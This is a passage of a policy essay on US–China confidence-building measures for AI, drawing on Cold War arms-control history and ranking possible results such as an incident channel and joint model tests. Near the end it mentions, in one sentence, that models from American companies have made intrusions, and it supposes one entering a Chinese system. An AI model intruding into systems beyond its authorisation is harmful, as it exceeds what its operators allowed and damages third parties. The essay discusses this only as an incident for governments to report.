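Governments have tried many small steps of this kind, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military CBMs* lists building mutual trust as one of their purposes. The University of Tübingen's *CBM Dataset Manual* defines them more narrowly as reciprocated measures that reduce the potential for military surprise. A measure can meet this definition without building trust. For example, if a country announces a military exercise in advance, its neighbours may be less alarmed but still dislike it.

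The longest European experiment began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1981 the Soviet Union held a large exercise near Poland, and the American government complained that the notice left out required details. But in 1986 the same states adopted stricter rules in Stockholm, with 42 days' notice, a threshold of 13,000 troops and inspections that the host could not refuse. A year later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles.

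This looks like the sequence that Xiao and others hope for, and the early rules did give the negotiators something to improve. But the process took eleven years, and Gorbachev came to power the year before the Stockholm agreement. His change of policy explains the sudden progress at least as well as accumulated trust does. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024) notes that exercises remained a point of conflict despite the measures. The missile treaty and the Open Skies agreement, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory, have since collapsed, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

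The Atlantic Council also found little success with China. As the weaker military power, China has worried that openness would reveal its vulnerabilities. It could have the same worry about AI, since an honest account of its companies' computing power would show the United States how well the chip controls were working.

Broader data do not settle the question. The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* covers 303 treaties and organisations over the years 1945 to 2006, but scores them by how effective they should be rather than by what happened afterwards. Even if rivals with strong measures fought less, the measures might not be the reason, because governments are more likely to sign them when relations are already improving. The Center for a New American Security, which proposed such measures for military AI in a 2021 report, called them "not a panacea", though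 it was referring to inadvertent war, a narrower problem than distrust.

Cooperation on narcotics offers a more recent test. ICAS, a Washington think tank, credits it with "tangible results" and points to a 27% fall in American overdose deaths in 2024. China's part in that is uncertain, because deaths had begun to fall in 2023, before the two countries' working group first met. The improvement did not build much trust. In February 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs on China and accused it of failing to stop the flow of fentanyl chemicals. Joint work on climate and health was also useful but did little for the wider relationship.

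### Must trust come first, and can verification replace it?

Some people would build trust before attempting practical work. *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that the two governments could reduce their "trust deficit" by recommitting to the principles of respect and cooperation that guided their earlier rapprochement. In the 1970s, however, both governments feared the Soviet Union, which gave them a strong reason to keep their word. Without such a reason, either government could easily endorse principles it does not intend to follow.

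The United States and the Soviet Union also set up their hotline soon after the Cuban crisis, when they trusted each other very little, so some agreements clearly do not require trust. A second commentary in China-US Focus takes the same view of AI. It calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and recommends limited cooperation based on a shared understanding of the risks, although it says many in China think formal cooperation on sensitive technology is not worth the risk when distrust is so deep.

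Others hope to avoid the problem of trust through verification, since neither side has to believe the other's promises if it can check what the other does. But inspecting a secret model also takes some trust, because its owner has to let the inspectors in. Jervis points out that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a government won't become aggressive later.

Verification is not always necessary either. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons deployed abroad and at sea, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both leaders acted without a treaty or inspections. But relations were already good, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept its commitments.

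James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable model for AI, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines, China Daily reported. These need less verification, but each side also learns less from them about the other's intentions.

A final objection is that talks without results make matters worse. Just before the Washington summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, told readers to expect little agreement. Low expectations may protect the talks, because the two governments cannot break promises they have not made. The Brookings commentary on the Geneva talks recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, with export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda.

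The unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has continued despite very few visible results. After twelve rounds, its most tangible output was a joint glossary, according to China Focus. Official talks have less room to go without results, because governments announce what they will do. The two governments have now publicly promised an incident channel. If nobody is answering messages on it a year after the announcement, they will have reason to trust each other less than if they had never agreed to it.

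### Which AI results would be worth most?

A convincing result requires a sacrifice that an uncooperative government would hesitate to make, and each side can confirm the result without relying on the other's word. Visible commitments also help because officials find them harder to abandon quietly. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Possible result | Cost | Visibility | Ease of checking |
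|---|---|---|---|
| Republishing the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons | Very low | High | Low: nobody can inspect the weapons systems |
| Non-binding safety guidelines for frontier models | Low | High | Medium: testers can check released models |
| An AI dialogue session in a month without a summit | Low | High, if announced | High |
| Weekly test messages on the incident channel | Low, except in a crisis | High, if the governments publish response rates | High |
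| A joint test of a model that both can download | Low to medium | High, if they publish the scores | High: either side can repeat it |
| A typhoon-warning trial in Vietnam | Low: a few million dollars | High | High |
| Sharing examples of attempted misuse | Medium | Low | Low: neither side knows what the other left out |
| A prompt warning about a real accident | High: embarrassment and lost secrets | Low at first | Medium: the recipient can search its own systems |
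| Keeping the weights of dangerous models private | High, especially for Chinese companies | Medium | Medium: a published model is easy to find, a secret transfer is not |

Most results that are easy to check also demand little of a government, so they would be better evidence of officials' competence than of their government's willingness to cooperate. The joint test is the best of these for a first project because it directly concerns AI safety and requires engineers from both countries to work together.

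Answering a test message is politically harder when relations are tense. Almost any government would reply in a calm week, but China refused to take the Pentagon's call after the balloon incident in 2023. A Chinese reply the day after an American arms sale to Taiwan would therefore be much more informative, as would an American reply during a tariff dispute.

A prompt warning about a real accident would be the most persuasive step either government is likely to take soon. Neither can choose when an accident happens, but American companies have disclosed several intrusions by their models this year, so the United States may well have the first opportunity. If one of those models entered a Chinese system, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese investigators found out, even if the two governments had not yet settled the channel's rules. That would be close to what Osgood proposed, and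 China could do the same when a Chinese model caused trouble.
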